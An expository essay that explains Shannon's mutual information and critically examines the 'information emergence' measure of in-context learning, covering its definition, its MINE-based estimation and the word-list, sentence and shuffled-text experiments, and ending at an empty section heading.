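# Mutual information and information flow as explanations of in-context learning

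## In-context learning, mutual information and two meanings of faithfulness

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to do a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to the weights it learned in training. For example, given the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a capable model will most likely continue with "late", although nothing in the prompt mentions opposites. Researchers still dispute how the model gets from the examples to the answer. Some explain the process as a movement of information, between the words of the prompt and from each layer of the network to the next, and try to measure how much information moves. *Quantifying Semantic Emergence in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt. Its measure, information emergence (IE), compares the mutual information between successive layers for a token in context with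 the same quantity for tokens on their own. The paper's central claim is "the richer the semantics, the higher the IE".

### From a prompt to a hidden state

Each worked example in the prompt, such as "hot: cold", is called a demonstration, or shot. The vocabulary comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. Brown and colleagues tested it with an instruction alone (zero-shot), with one demonstration (one-shot) and with as many demonstrations as its input would hold, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% in the few-shot setting.

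Those trivia scores are a little puzzling, because a worked question about one fact does not supply the answer to a question about another. The demonstrations must have helped in some other way, perhaps by showing what sort of answer the task calls for. Brown and colleagues distinguished an outer loop, the training that adjusts the weights, from an inner loop, which runs while the model reads a prompt and which they called in-context learning. They deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task in the inner loop or only recognises one from its training. *When Context Sticks* (2026) still uses the same two loops to describe in-context learning.

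Software first splits the prompt into tokens, each a word or a piece of one. In GPT-2, a country's name with a space before it is a different token from the same name without the space. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer produces one vector for each token position, called the hidden state of that position at that layer. The smallest model that Brown and colleagues trained had 12 layers and 768 numbers in each hidden state; GPT-3 itself had 96 layers and 12,288 numbers in each hidden state.

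Within each layer, two components add to each hidden state. Attention brings in information from other positions, and a small network processes each position separately. In the models discussed here, attention is causal, so each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The hidden states for "hot" are therefore the same whatever follows that word, while the hidden state for the final colon can draw on the whole prompt. The model predicts the next token from the final colon's hidden state after the last layer. Anything the demonstrations contribute to the answer for "late" has to reach that colon through attention, which is why researchers look for in-context learning in the information that moves between positions.

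*Label Words are Anchors* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) also uses the term "information flow", but computes it from how sensitive the model's loss is to each attention weight, without using mutual information.

This computation is deterministic. Asiaee (2026) points out in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that a fixed input gives fixed activations, and randomness enters only when someone samples the inputs. A chatbot may answer the same question in two ways because the software around the model draws each next token at random from the model's probabilities, but that draw happens after the last layer has finished. This matters a good deal when someone wants to measure how much information a hidden state carries.

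### Entropy and mutual information

The quantities come from Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, who wanted to know how much a telegraph or telephone line can carry. The entropy of a random variable X is its average uncertainty:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum is over every value x that X can take, and base-2 logarithms give the result in bits. If X is a fair choice among 16 words, each word has probability 1/16 and the entropy is log₂ 16 = 4 bits, so four well-chosen yes-or-no questions identify the word. Unequal probabilities lower the entropy, which reaches zero only when the outcome is certain. Shannon described a toy language of 16 words with probabilities between 0.01 and 0.16. He did not print its entropy, but his probabilities give about 3.66 bits per word.

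Now sort 16 equally likely words into four categories of four: animals, colours, countries and foods. Let X be the word and Y its category. The category alone has an entropy of 2 bits. Someone who learns the category still has four words to choose from, so the conditional entropy H(X|Y), the average uncertainty about X for a person who knows Y, is also 2 bits. In the other direction no uncertainty remains, because the word settles the category, and H(Y|X) = 0. The chain rule connects these numbers to the entropy of the pair:

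H(X, Y) = H(Y) + H(X|Y) = H(X) + H(Y|X)

which here reads 2 + 2 = 4 + 0. Mutual information is the amount by which knowledge of one variable reduces the uncertainty about the other:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

The word and its category share 4 − 2 = 2 bits, and the other two forms give the same answer. Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the variables are independent. For variables with finitely many possible values, like these, it cannot exceed the entropy of either one.

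Shannon used mutual information to measure the rate at which a noisy line transmits information. Suppose that a source sends 1,000 binary digits a second, with zeros and ones equally common, and that noise flips one digit in a hundred. About 990 digits a second arrive correctly, but the rate is only 919 bits a second, because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong and so is left with 0.081 bits of uncertainty about each one. If half the digits are wrong, about 500 a second are still right by chance, but the line transmits no information. A line that reversed every digit would have an accuracy of zero and a rate of 1,000 bits a second. Mutual information and accuracy can therefore disagree completely even in a very simple channel, and a disagreement between them does not by itself show which is the better measure of anything else.

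By the chain rule, the entropy of a sequence of any length is the entropy of its first word, plus the entropy of the second word given the first, and so on. Two independent draws from the 16 words have 8 bits of entropy. If the second word must differ from the first, the total is 4 + log₂ 15, or about 7.91 bits. No term can be negative, so extending a sequence never reduces its entropy, whether or not the sequence means anything.

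All of these quantities are properties of a distribution, not of a single message. Shannon's example was a machine that calculates the digits of π. It can produce only one sequence, so its entropy is zero, however random the digits look. Similarly, a single prompt in a deterministic network yields only one hidden state at each position and layer, so the mutual information between any two of those states is zero.

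To get a larger number, a researcher has to specify a population of prompts, and the number then describes both that population and the network. Replacing 16 equally likely words with 256 doubles the entropy of the word from 4 bits to 8, although the network has not changed and any word in both sets still produces the same hidden state when it comes first in the prompt. Chen and colleagues list the need for a distribution as a limitation of their work. They add that their estimator is hard to interpret on ordinary tasks, where texts vary in length and a given position has no fixed role. "The mutual information of a sentence" is therefore shorthand for a value at some position across many sentences.

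### Why information is not meaning

In the second paragraph of his paper's introduction, Shannon set meaning aside. He wrote that messages often refer to things in the world, but "these semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem". The message matters to the engineer as one of a set of possible messages, because the system has to work for all of them. Weaver, in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction*, the text that accompanied Shannon's theory in book form, wrote that a message full of meaning and a message of pure nonsense can contain exactly the same amount of information.

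A communication line doesn't understand the text it carries, and the mutual information between its two ends can be higher for nonsense than for English. Shannon printed an example of random text made from the 26 letters and a space, all equally likely ("XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ" and so on). Such text carries log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits, per symbol. He put the redundancy of ordinary English at roughly 50%, meaning that the structure of the language determines about half of what a person writes. For English written with the same 27 symbols, his figures imply about 2.4 bits per symbol. If the line makes no errors, the mutual information between its ends equals the entropy of the text, so it is about twice as high for the random text as for English.

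Weaver added that the engineering side of communication might still bear on the semantic side. One connection is that meaning affects the statistics of text. A writer with something to say can't put just any word after the last one, so in meaningful text earlier words reduce the uncertainty about later ones, and that reduction is a mutual information. Shannon showed how closely such statistics can imitate English when he generated text by choosing each word according to how often it follows the word before. The result included "attack on an English writer that the character of this", which he thought not at all unreasonable as English. But nobody meant anything by it, so statistical dependence between words can also exist without meaning. The definitions therefore don't settle whether semantic richness raises the mutual information inside a language model, and Shannon's remark doesn't rule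 it out, so the question is empirical.

### Two kinds of faithfulness

Chen and colleagues say that their measure, IE, has "semantics faithfulness", meaning that IE should rise as semantic richness increases. Faithfulness in this sense is a relation between a number and the meaning of a text. To test it, an experimenter needs a way to tell which texts are richer without using IE. Otherwise the claim is true by definition, a real danger here because the paper also quantifies semantics by the same difference that IE computes. The experimenter also has to vary richness while holding constant the other things that affect mutual information, especially the length of the text and the number of possible inputs. Comparing a whole sentence with its own first three words is a poor test, since the longer text has more meaning and also, by the chain rule, at least as much entropy. Comparing the same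 words in proper and scrambled order is closer to a fair test.

In interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, "faithful" normally has a different meaning. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define a faithful interpretation as one that accurately reflects the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. They contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing the interpretation seems to people. To show how much the two can differ, they imagine an explanation system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted content words more convincing, so they trust the model at the right times and do better at their task, even though the highlights describe nothing that happened inside the model.

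The same authors advise against using human judgement of an explanation's quality to test faithfulness, because it measures plausibility instead. Chen and colleagues support semantic faithfulness partly by saying that the rise of IE matches the intuition that a sentence becomes more definite as it goes on. That may be a fair argument about meaning, but it doesn't support a claim about what the model computes.

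This section uses "causal faithfulness" for the usual requirement, which concerns the steps between a model's input and output. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) require an explanation to give the same outputs as the model and to predict intermediate values at each layer that closely match the model's own, over a stated distribution of inputs. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) similarly warn against "just-so" stories that have no connection with a model's internal workings. The appropriate test is to intervene on the model, by changing a hidden state or cutting a connection between positions, and see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

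Such tests are rarely conclusive. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that an explanation would have to be checked against the model's true reasoning process, which is usually unknown for complex models. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should in any case be treated as a matter of degree, since every explanation simplifies and will fail on some input.

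IE can't be assessed for causal faithfulness by itself, because a number isn't an explanation and doesn't describe any intermediate steps to compare with the model's. Researchers first have to add a claim about the model, for example that the positions where IE rises are the ones the answer depends on. They can then test that claim with an intervention.

The first question is whether mutual information rises as meaning becomes richer, even where accuracy, exact match (whether the output is identical to the expected answer) and loss (the model's average surprise at the correct next token) fail to track the change, as Chen and colleagues maintain. The second is whether such a rise would explain in-context learning. Mutual information could track meaning without explaining how the model learns from context, just as a doctor can track a fever without knowing which infection is causing it. To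 explain how "hot: cold, tall: short, early:" leads to "late", the rise in mutual information would have to reflect something the model uses to produce that word, and removing what it reflects would have to change the answer.

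## How information emergence is defined and computed

IE is the difference between two mutual informations, each between a token's hidden state before a layer and its hidden state after it. In one case the token is at the end of a text, and in the other it is the model's whole input. Chen and colleagues interpret the difference as the meaning a model extracts from the text as a whole, beyond what the separate tokens carry. They call this emergence because it concerns a whole and its parts, and distinguish it from the more common sense of the word, which refers to abilities that larger language models have and small ones lack.

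### Macro and micro variables

The definition treats a model's layers as a Markov process, in which the next state depends only on the present state. Each layer is one step of the process, where a step would usually be a moment in time. The hidden states that enter a layer are the present state, and those that leave it are the next.

This is a fair description of all the hidden states taken together, since a layer in these models has no other input, but not of the hidden state at a single position. In "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", the final colon's hidden state after a layer depends on its hidden state before the layer and on what attention brought in from the earlier words.

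A micro variable, in the paper's terms, is a token that depends only on its own hidden state in the layer before. The first token of any text is one, because it has nothing earlier to draw on. A macro variable is a token that depends on all the tokens in the text, as the last one does. Let M(l) be the last token's hidden state as it enters layer l, and M(l+1) its hidden state as it leaves. Let mₜ(l) and mₜ(l+1) be the same two states for token t when that token is the entire input. For a text of T tokens, the strength of IE in layer l is

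E(l) = I(M(l); M(l+1)) − (1/T) Σₜ I(mₜ(l); mₜ(l+1))

The first term is the macro mutual information. The second is the average of the micro mutual informations.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the formula with the input "large language model", which they count as three tokens. For the macro term, the model processes the whole phrase, and the researcher records the hidden state of "model" before and after the layer. For the micro terms, the model processes "large", "language" and "model" in three separate runs, so no token receives information from the others. With invented values of 9 bits for the macro term and 5, 4 and 3 bits for the micro terms, the mean of the micro terms is 4 bits, and IE is 9 − 4 = 5 bits.

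Mutual information is computed over a population of texts, so in practice "large language model" would be one row in a data set of several hundred thousand three-token texts. The macro value would describe the third position across all rows, and each micro value would describe all the tokens that occur at one position.

For the first token of a text, the macro and micro terms are the same quantity, so its IE should be zero. But a table of IE values for lists of countries begins at 4.69, so it probably shows the macro term without the micro term subtracted. The formula also doesn't use the model's probabilities for the next token, although Chen and colleagues describe IE as the confidence with which a model predicts that token "with a lower entropy in semantics".

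To follow IE through a text, Chen and colleagues treat each position in turn as the last one, which is easy because causal attention prevents later tokens from affecting earlier ones. They then average E(l) over the layers to get one number per position. For lists such as "France, Mexico, Egypt, Russia," they simplified the calculation by subtracting the value for the first word instead of an average, because the words gave similar micro values at every position. They kept the average for ordinary sentences, where the micro values varied with position.

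### The parity example

The paper uses a toy process that doesn't involve language to show how a whole can behave differently from its parts. The input is a string of T binary digits, with every string equally likely, and one step turns it into a new string of the same length. A string's parity is whether its digits add up to an even or an odd number. The output has the same parity as the input with probability γ and the opposite parity otherwise, and is random in every other way.

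With three digits and γ = 0.9, the process starting from 000, which is even, reaches each of the even strings 000, 011, 101 and 110 with probability 0.9/4 = 0.225, and each of the four odd strings with probability 0.1/4 = 0.025. Half the strings in each group begin with 1, so the first output digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The same is true of the other two digits and of every other starting string. An input digit therefore gives no information about the output digit in the same position, and the micro mutual information is exactly 0.

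Parity, on the other hand, is fairly predictable. Even and odd strings are equally common, so the parity of the output has 1 bit of entropy. Someone who knows the parity of the input is uncertain only about whether it flipped, and that uncertainty is the binary entropy of γ:

H₂(γ) = −γ log₂ γ − (1 − γ) log₂(1 − γ)

The macro mutual information is therefore 1 − H₂(γ). Since the micro term is 0, the difference between the two equals the macro term, which for γ = 0.9 is 1 − 0.469, or about 0.53 bits. The difference is 0 at γ = 0.5 and rises to 1 bit at γ = 1. It is also 1 bit at γ = 0, where the parity always flips, just as Shannon's line that reverses every digit loses no information. Chen and colleagues give only the transition probabilities, from which the values in bits are calculated here.

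Parity in this example is a coarse summary of the tokens. It sorts eight strings into two classes and can't be determined from any single digit. The example shows that a summary of many parts can be predictable even when no part is. IE doesn't compute a summary of that kind for a transformer, because its macro variable is the full hidden vector of one token.

### The source in causal emergence

Chen and colleagues took the idea from research on causal emergence, which compares descriptions of one system at a fine (micro) and a coarse (macro) scale. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013), in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, built causal models of simple systems at both scales and scored them by effective information. This is the mutual information between one state and the next when every starting state is equally likely. *Flickering Emergences* explains the equal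 probabilities as a statistical approximation of an experiment, because they remove bias towards states the system visits often. Hoel and colleagues found that effective information could be highest at the macro scale, even though the micro mechanisms completely determined the macro ones.

A system with four states shows how this can happen. From state 1, 2 or 3, it moves to one of those three at random, and from state 4 it stays where it is. With all four states equally likely, the effective information is 2 − ¾ log₂ 3, or about 0.81 bits. Merging states 1, 2 and 3 into a single state A and renaming state 4 as B gives a system in which A always leads to A and B to B. With A and B equally likely, the effective information is 1 bit. It rises because the merger discards only the random movement among states 1, 2 and 3. Other mergers can lower the effective information. *Emergence and Causality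 in Complex Systems* describes a network of four binary variables with an effective information of 1.15, which rises to 1.55 under one way of combining the states and falls to 0.18 under another.

The gain in the four-state system comes from changing the weights. If states 1 to 4 keep their equal probabilities, A has a probability of ¾, and the macro mutual information is 0.81 bits, the same as the micro value. *Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) explains that ordinary mutual information can never be higher at the macro scale than at the complete micro scale, because a macro state computed from the micro state can't carry more information about the future than the micro state does. This result is known as the data processing inequality. Hoel and colleagues avoided this limit by giving each scale its own equal weights, but Rosas and colleagues object that the result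 may count transitions that the system never makes in practice.

Their own theory, which is where the parity example comes from, compares a feature of the whole system with the parts one at a time. A feature V is emergent if it carries information about the future that no single part carries. To detect this they compute

Ψ = I(V; V′) − Σⱼ I(Xⱼ; V′)

where V′ is the later value of the feature and Xⱼ is the present state of part j. They tried it on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules and form patterns that travel across the board. With V as the types of pattern present on a board of 225 cells, I(V; V′) was 0.99 and Ψ was 0.58. A positive Ψ is enough to establish emergence, but a negative one proves nothing, because the sum counts information several times if several parts share it.

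IE keeps the terms macro and micro from Rosas and colleagues, along with the parity example and the idea of subtracting the parts from the whole. It drops the equal weights and uses whatever hidden states the chosen texts produce. Its micro terms come from separate runs of the model and measure the information a token's hidden state carries about its own next state, whereas Rosas and colleagues measure the information each part carries about the next state of the whole. IE also subtracts the average of the parts instead of their sum.

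None of these changes affects the parity example, where every part contributes 0 and both formulas give 0.53 bits. They do matter in a system of three independent fair digits that stay the same at every step. If V is all three digits, V shares 3 bits with its future and each digit shares 1 bit, so Ψ = 3 − 3 = 0, which is reasonable because the digits don't interact. Replacing the sum with an average gives 3 − 1 = 2 bits, and ten digits would give 9. Neither paper makes this comparison, but it suggests that IE would be positive, and would grow with the length of the text, if the last position only stored a list of unrelated words.

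IE also departs from Rosas and colleagues in its choice of macro variable. They prove that a feature can't be emergent in their sense if it can be computed from a single part. If the parts are token positions, then IE's macro variable, the hidden state at the last position, is a single part and can't qualify. They also stress that emergence depends on how one divides the system. Dividing a hidden vector into its separate numbers might give a different answer, but IE doesn't measure those numbers.

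One of their other examples is closer to what attention does. The parity of all the digits determines the first digit of the next string, and its remaining digits are random. The whole string predicts the new first digit perfectly, which is 1 bit of information, although no single digit predicts it at all. IE's macro term compares a position with itself, so here it would be 0, because the old first digit doesn't predict the new one. Likewise, new information that attention brings to the last position doesn't count towards the macro term for that layer. It can count only from the next layer on, once the position already holds it.

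### How the estimate works

In these toy systems, we can calculate the mutual information by adding up the probabilities. But nobody knows the exact distribution of a model's hidden states, so Chen and colleagues estimate the mutual information with MINE, which Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*.

MINE starts from another way of writing mutual information. Let P be the distribution of true pairs (x, y), and Q the distribution of pairs whose members come from separate draws. For each true pair, take the logarithm of how many times likelier it is under P than under Q. The average of these logarithms is the mutual information. A theorem of Donsker and Varadhan turns the calculation into a search:

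I(X; Y) = the highest value, over all functions T, of E_P[T] − log E_Q[exp(T)]

Here T assigns a number to each pair, E_P is the average over true pairs, and E_Q is the average over pairs from separate draws. Whatever T is, the expression can't exceed the true mutual information, and it reaches that value when T equals the logarithm of the ratio, up to an additive constant.

For example, a fair binary digit and an exact copy of it share 1 bit. Let T give a score of c to pairs that match and 0 to pairs that don't. True pairs always match, and pairs from separate draws match half the time. If we replace e with 2 to get a result in bits, the expression becomes c − log₂((2ᶜ + 1)/2). It equals 0 at c = 0, about 0.42 at c = 1, 0.83 at c = 3 and 0.999 at c = 10. Better choices of T bring the value closer to 1 bit without exceeding it.

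In MINE, T is a small neural network, the critic, and the search consists of training it. Chen and colleagues use a critic of ten layers, each with an output half as wide as its input. For one position and one layer of the language model, the procedure is as follows:

1. The language model reads about 300,000 texts of equal length, and the researcher saves the hidden state at the chosen position before and after the layer.
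2. The two hidden states from the same text, joined end to end, form a true pair. Shuffling the second member across the texts gives pairs whose members come from different texts.
3. The critic scores all the pairs, and training adjusts its weights to raise the Donsker-Varadhan expression. This continues for up to 10,000 epochs, or passes through the data.
4. The highest value from any epoch becomes the estimate, after multiplication by log₂ e, about 1.44, to convert it to bits.

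The texts must be equally long so that each position plays the same role in all of them. The lists of countries therefore use 25 countries whose names are single tokens. Taking every ordered list of four different countries gives 25 × 24 × 23 × 22 = 303,600 lists. The ordinary text was 300,000 eight-token sequences from each of two collections of questions and answers, and every sequence began at the start of a sentence.

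Belghazi and colleagues trained their critic on small random batches and corrected a bias this causes in the training signal. Chen and colleagues instead put all the texts into one batch. Each estimate took them about 40 minutes on one graphics card. An 18-layer model such as Gemma-2B would need 144 estimates for eight-token texts, which would take about four days at that rate, not counting any extra runs for the micro terms.

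Keeping the highest value can overestimate the mutual information, because a critic trained on a finite sample can memorise pairs, and the published algorithm includes no check on fresh texts. If the averages covered the whole population of texts, no critic could exceed the true value. The formula in Belghazi and colleagues is the better one for reproducing the method, because the IE paper describes minimising an expression that MINE maximises and leaves the exponential out of its step-by-step algorithm. Both discrepancies look like slips of notation.

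### Limits that follow from the definition

Computing IE requires access to hidden states, which the developers of closed models such as GPT-4 don't release. Chen and colleagues propose having GPT-2 XL or Gemma read text that GPT-4 wrote, then estimating IE from the smaller model's hidden states. This estimate describes GPT-4's text as the smaller model processes it. It doesn't measure how well GPT-4 itself extracts meaning from what it reads, because the calculation uses none of GPT-4's hidden states.

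IE also can't score a single prompt such as "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", because it gives one value for a whole population of prompts, including those that the model answers wrongly. The trained critic gives each pair of hidden states its own number, which for a perfect critic would be the logarithm of the ratio for that pair plus an unknown constant. But IE uses only the averages, and the paper doesn't propose a score for individual prompts.

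IE also cannot show which earlier token supplied the information. Suppose every prompt consists of two independent words, each chosen from 16 equally likely ones, followed by a colon. One network stores the first word at the colon, another stores the second word there, and each passes the stored word unchanged through the next layer. The macro mutual information for that layer is 4 bits in both networks, and it would still be 4 bits if neither network used the stored word in its answer. A researcher could find out which word the colon holds by measuring the mutual information between the colon's hidden state and each word separately, or by changing one word at a time and checking whether that hidden state changes.

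## Experiments on word lists, natural sentences and shuffled text

Existing data sets for in-context learning don't provide the large populations of equally long texts that IE requires. Chen and colleagues therefore generated lists of words and took short sequences from ordinary prose, some of which they shuffled. They ran these through GPT2-large (812 million parameters), GPT2-XL (1.6 billion), Gemma (2.5 billion) and OpenLlama (3 billion).

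### Lists of countries, animals and colours

Each of the 303,600 country lists contains four of 25 countries, with a comma after each one. The animal lists contain five of 16 animals (524,160 lists) and the colour lists five of 15 colours (360,360 lists). Chen and colleagues count each item with its comma as one demonstration, though "France," lacks the question and answer of a usual worked example. The only task is to continue the list with another word of the same kind.

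Chen and colleagues report the following values for GPT2-XL, in bits and averaged over the layers. The last column comes from lists that use only 15 of the 25 countries.

| Position | Countries | Animals | Colours | 15 countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 4.69 | 2.82 | 3.60 | 3.26 |
| Comma | 4.69 | 2.83 | 3.60 | 3.26 |
| Item 2 | 9.46 | 6.88 | 7.36 | 7.22 |
| Comma | 9.37 | 6.85 | 7.29 | 7.22 |
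| Item 3 | 15.32 | 11.08 | 11.15 | 11.44 |
| Comma | 15.02 | 10.95 | 11.08 | 11.35 |
| Item 4 | 28.44 | 16.83 | 15.86 | 17.15 |
| Comma | 29.47 | 16.09 | 14.96 | 17.33 |

These values are labelled IE, but they are the macro mutual information with nothing subtracted. Another table in the paper confirms this, because averaging its layer-by-layer mutual information for the animal lists reproduces the animal column above to within about 0.01 bits. Subtracting the first word's value from each value in the country column gives the actual IE: 0, 0, 4.77, 4.68, 10.63, 10.33, 23.75 and 24.78 bits. This lowers every value equally, so the pattern doesn't change.

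The value generally rises at each new item and hardly changes at the comma that follows. Chen and colleagues conclude that IE rises during in-context learning only when a new demonstration appears. This fits GPT2-XL fairly well, since no comma changes its value by much more than 1 bit, but it doesn't hold for the two larger models at the end of the country lists. In OpenLlama the value rises from 52.28 bits at the fourth country to 85.61 at the comma after it, almost as much as it rises at the country itself, although the lists have only about 18.2 bits of entropy. In Gemma the value falls from 44.08 to 36.37 bits at the same comma.

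Chen and colleagues also report that larger models have higher IE, but the four models agree to within a quarter of a bit for the first three countries. They differ by more only at the fourth, with values of 27.59 for GPT2-large, 28.44 for GPT2-XL, 44.08 for Gemma and 52.28 for OpenLlama. These models come from three families, so size isn't the only difference between them. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Quantifying Emergence in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the same work, that GPT2-large and GPT2-XL share their training data, preprocessing and architecture. That pair gives the cleanest comparison by size, and GPT2-XL, with double the weights, is 0.85 bits higher at the fourth country.

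A list of four countries has more possible values than a list of three, though whether it means more is debatable. There are 25 possible lists of one country, 600 of two, 13,800 of three and 303,600 of four, and this growth in variety could produce a staircase even if meaning played no part. The commas don't help distinguish the two explanations, because a comma that appears in the same place in every list adds neither meaning nor variety.

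The lists drawn from 15 countries come closer to separating the two explanations. "France, Mexico, Egypt, Russia," means the same whether the pool has 15 countries or 25, yet the smaller pool lowers the value at the fourth country from 28.44 to 17.15 bits, which suggests that variety matters a great deal. However, the smaller pool allows only 15 × 14 × 13 × 12 = 32,760 different lists, about a tenth of the sample that Chen and colleagues consider necessary for a good estimate, so some of the drop may come from the smaller sample.

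Lists that mix countries and animals reach 17.45 bits at the fourth item, and lists that mix all three categories reach 16.45. The results give only mixed support to the idea that a single theme makes a list's meaning richer. Both mixtures are well below the 28.44 bits for countries alone, but animals alone reach 16.83 bits, which is less than countries mixed with animals. The paper doesn't state how many words of each kind went into the mixtures, so it is hard to separate the effect of mixing from the effect of a different number of choices.

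To find out when the growth stops, Chen and colleagues extended the lists to ten items and published the changes up to the seventh. In GPT2-XL, the value for countries rises by 5.86 bits at the third item, 13.12 at the fourth, 3.56 at the fifth, 1.75 at the sixth and 0.32 at the seventh. Across all four models and all three categories, the seventh item changes the value by between −3.54 and +3.26 bits. The growth doesn't always slow gradually. In Gemma, the value for animals jumps by 36.51 bits at the sixth item. Chen and colleagues conclude that these three categories tend to saturate at the seventh demonstration, but they warn against applying that number to in-context learning in general.

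They take saturation to mean that further demonstrations no longer make the meaning more definite. But the estimate might also stop rising because the sample is too small. There are about 2.4 billion ordered lists of seven countries, and a sample of 300,000 would contain roughly one in 8,000 of them.

### Sentences and labelled examples

With ordinary text, the curve rises smoothly instead of in steps. Chen and colleagues took their eight-token sequences from OpenOrca and OpenHermes, two large collections of questions and answers. Averaging their layer-by-layer values for GPT2-XL on OpenOrca gives 8.40 bits at the first token, then 13.70, 16.05, 16.96, 17.53, 17.70, 17.78 and 17.88. About 80% of the rise occurs by the third token. Chen and colleagues say the curve levels off around the sixth.

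This agrees with their view that a sentence becomes more definite as it goes on. But the number of different texts in the sample changes in a similar way. Many sentences begin with the same word and fewer with the same three words, so this number rises quickly at first and stops rising once all the texts are different. Length and variety increase together, as they do in the lists, and the experiment doesn't vary meaning separately from either.

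Comparing word lists with natural sentences raises a bigger problem for the claim that richer semantics always brings higher IE. At the seventh token, a country list reaches 28.44 bits in GPT2-XL and an OpenOrca sentence 17.78. Subtracting the micro terms widens the gap, leaving almost 24 bits for the country list and 7 or 8 for the sentence. Even the animal lists come to 14. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that demonstrations can improve a model's ability to capture semantics "beyond natural text". Yet most readers would find less meaning in "France, Mexico, Egypt, Russia" than in a sentence of the same length. If the claim is right, "richer" can't mean that the text conveys more to a reader.

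The values for single words vary, which complicates the subtraction. Chen and colleagues compared words from the beginning, middle and end of OpenOrca sentences, giving the model each word as its whole input. In GPT2-XL, the mutual information was 8.38 bits for first words, between 10.6 and 10.8 for words in the middle and 12.85 for last words. A model that receives a single word gets no information about where the word stood in its sentence, so any real difference must come from the words that tend to occupy each place, rather than from the sensitivity to position that Chen and colleagues describe. In Gemma, all the positions gave values between 10.4 and 10.7 bits. Chen and colleagues suspect that the models differ because their developers prepared the training data differently.

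Two further experiments used examples with labels, which are closer to typical in-context learning. In the first, each prompt had three examples of the form "happy sentiment: positive,". Emotion words of different lengths made the examples five, six and seven tokens long, for a total of 18. The value stayed level within each example and rose at the next one, so the steps don't depend on an example being two tokens long. The experiment doesn't show that they depend on a completed example, because everything after the emotion word is predictable. The word "sentiment" and the punctuation never change, and the emotion word determines the label. Giving the same word different labels in different prompts could show whether the label produces a step of its own.

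The second experiment used SST-2, a set of film reviews that people labelled as positive or negative. Each prompt contained three reviews, each followed by "The emotion of this sentence is" and the label, and then a fourth review with the label missing. IE rose with each new demonstration, and it also rose slowly within each review, as it does in ordinary sentences. This test is the most realistic but also the hardest to interpret. Some reviews take up 20 tokens and others 50, so the same position can fall in the first review of one prompt and the second review of another. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the uneven growth and large variance that result. They also didn't run a version with wrong or random labels, which would have kept the examples the same length while changing what the model could learn from them.

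### Shuffled sentences

The best evidence for the claim is in half a page of an appendix. Chen and colleagues shuffled the tokens within sentences from OpenOrca, turning, for example, "Today I went to the store with Mary." into "with . went store Mary the I to Today". The shuffled text has the same length and tokens as the original, so this design avoids the main weakness of the others. They report the mutual information at one layer of GPT2-XL, in bits, for seven positions. In the table below, "in context" is the macro term and "alone" is the micro term. The last two rows aren't in the paper but follow from its values by the definition of IE.

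| Text | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, in context | 8.34 | 13.37 | 16.02 | 15.93 | 17.30 | 17.24 | 17.27 |
| Normal, alone | 8.34 | 10.26 | 10.41 | 10.29 | 10.28 | 10.31 | 10.33 |
| Shuffled, in context | 8.31 | 11.52 | 11.66 | 11.81 | 11.77 | 11.29 | 11.55 |
| Shuffled, alone | 8.31 | 10.29 | 10.34 | 10.33 | 10.35 | 10.29 | 10.25 |
| Normal, IE | 0.00 | 4.07 | 6.35 | 6.11 | 7.38 | 7.26 | 7.24 |
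| Shuffled, IE | 0.00 | 2.22 | 2.01 | 1.99 | 1.85 | 1.31 | 1.53 |

At the seventh token, the micro terms average 10.03 bits for normal text and 10.02 for shuffled text. IE is therefore about 7.2 bits for normal text (17.27 − 10.03) and 1.5 bits for shuffled text (11.55 − 10.02). Since the micro terms are nearly equal, nearly all of the difference comes from the tokens in context. Shuffled IE falls slightly between the second token and the seventh, so length alone doesn't raise it.

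The variety of the inputs can't explain the drop in IE either. Randomly shuffling texts never reduces the entropy of the population, so if IE depended only on how varied the inputs are, shuffling would leave it unchanged or raise it. The drop must come from how the model processes scrambled text or from how well the critic handles the resulting hidden states.

Even so, shuffling removes meaning along with grammar and the familiar word sequences that a language model learns in training, and any of these might matter. Testing grammatical nonsense, such as sentences whose nouns and verbs all come from unrelated sentences, would help to separate them. So would reordering words in a way that changes the meaning without reducing it, as when "Mary saw Tom" becomes "Tom saw Mary". Chen and colleagues tried neither. Their test covers one model, one layer and one collection of texts, and they don't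 report how much the values vary from run to run.

The value for the first position is also odd. After a complete shuffle, the first token could come from anywhere in the sentence, so all seven positions would contain the same mixture of words and each alone would have about the same value. In the table, the first position has 8.31 bits and the others have about 10.3, almost exactly as in normal text. This pattern would fit a shuffle that left the first word in place, but the paper's example moves "Today" to the end. Perhaps the actual shuffle differed from the example. The difference between 7.2 and 1.5 bits is probably too large to depend on this detail, but someone should repeat the test before relying on the result.

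### An older use of shuffled text

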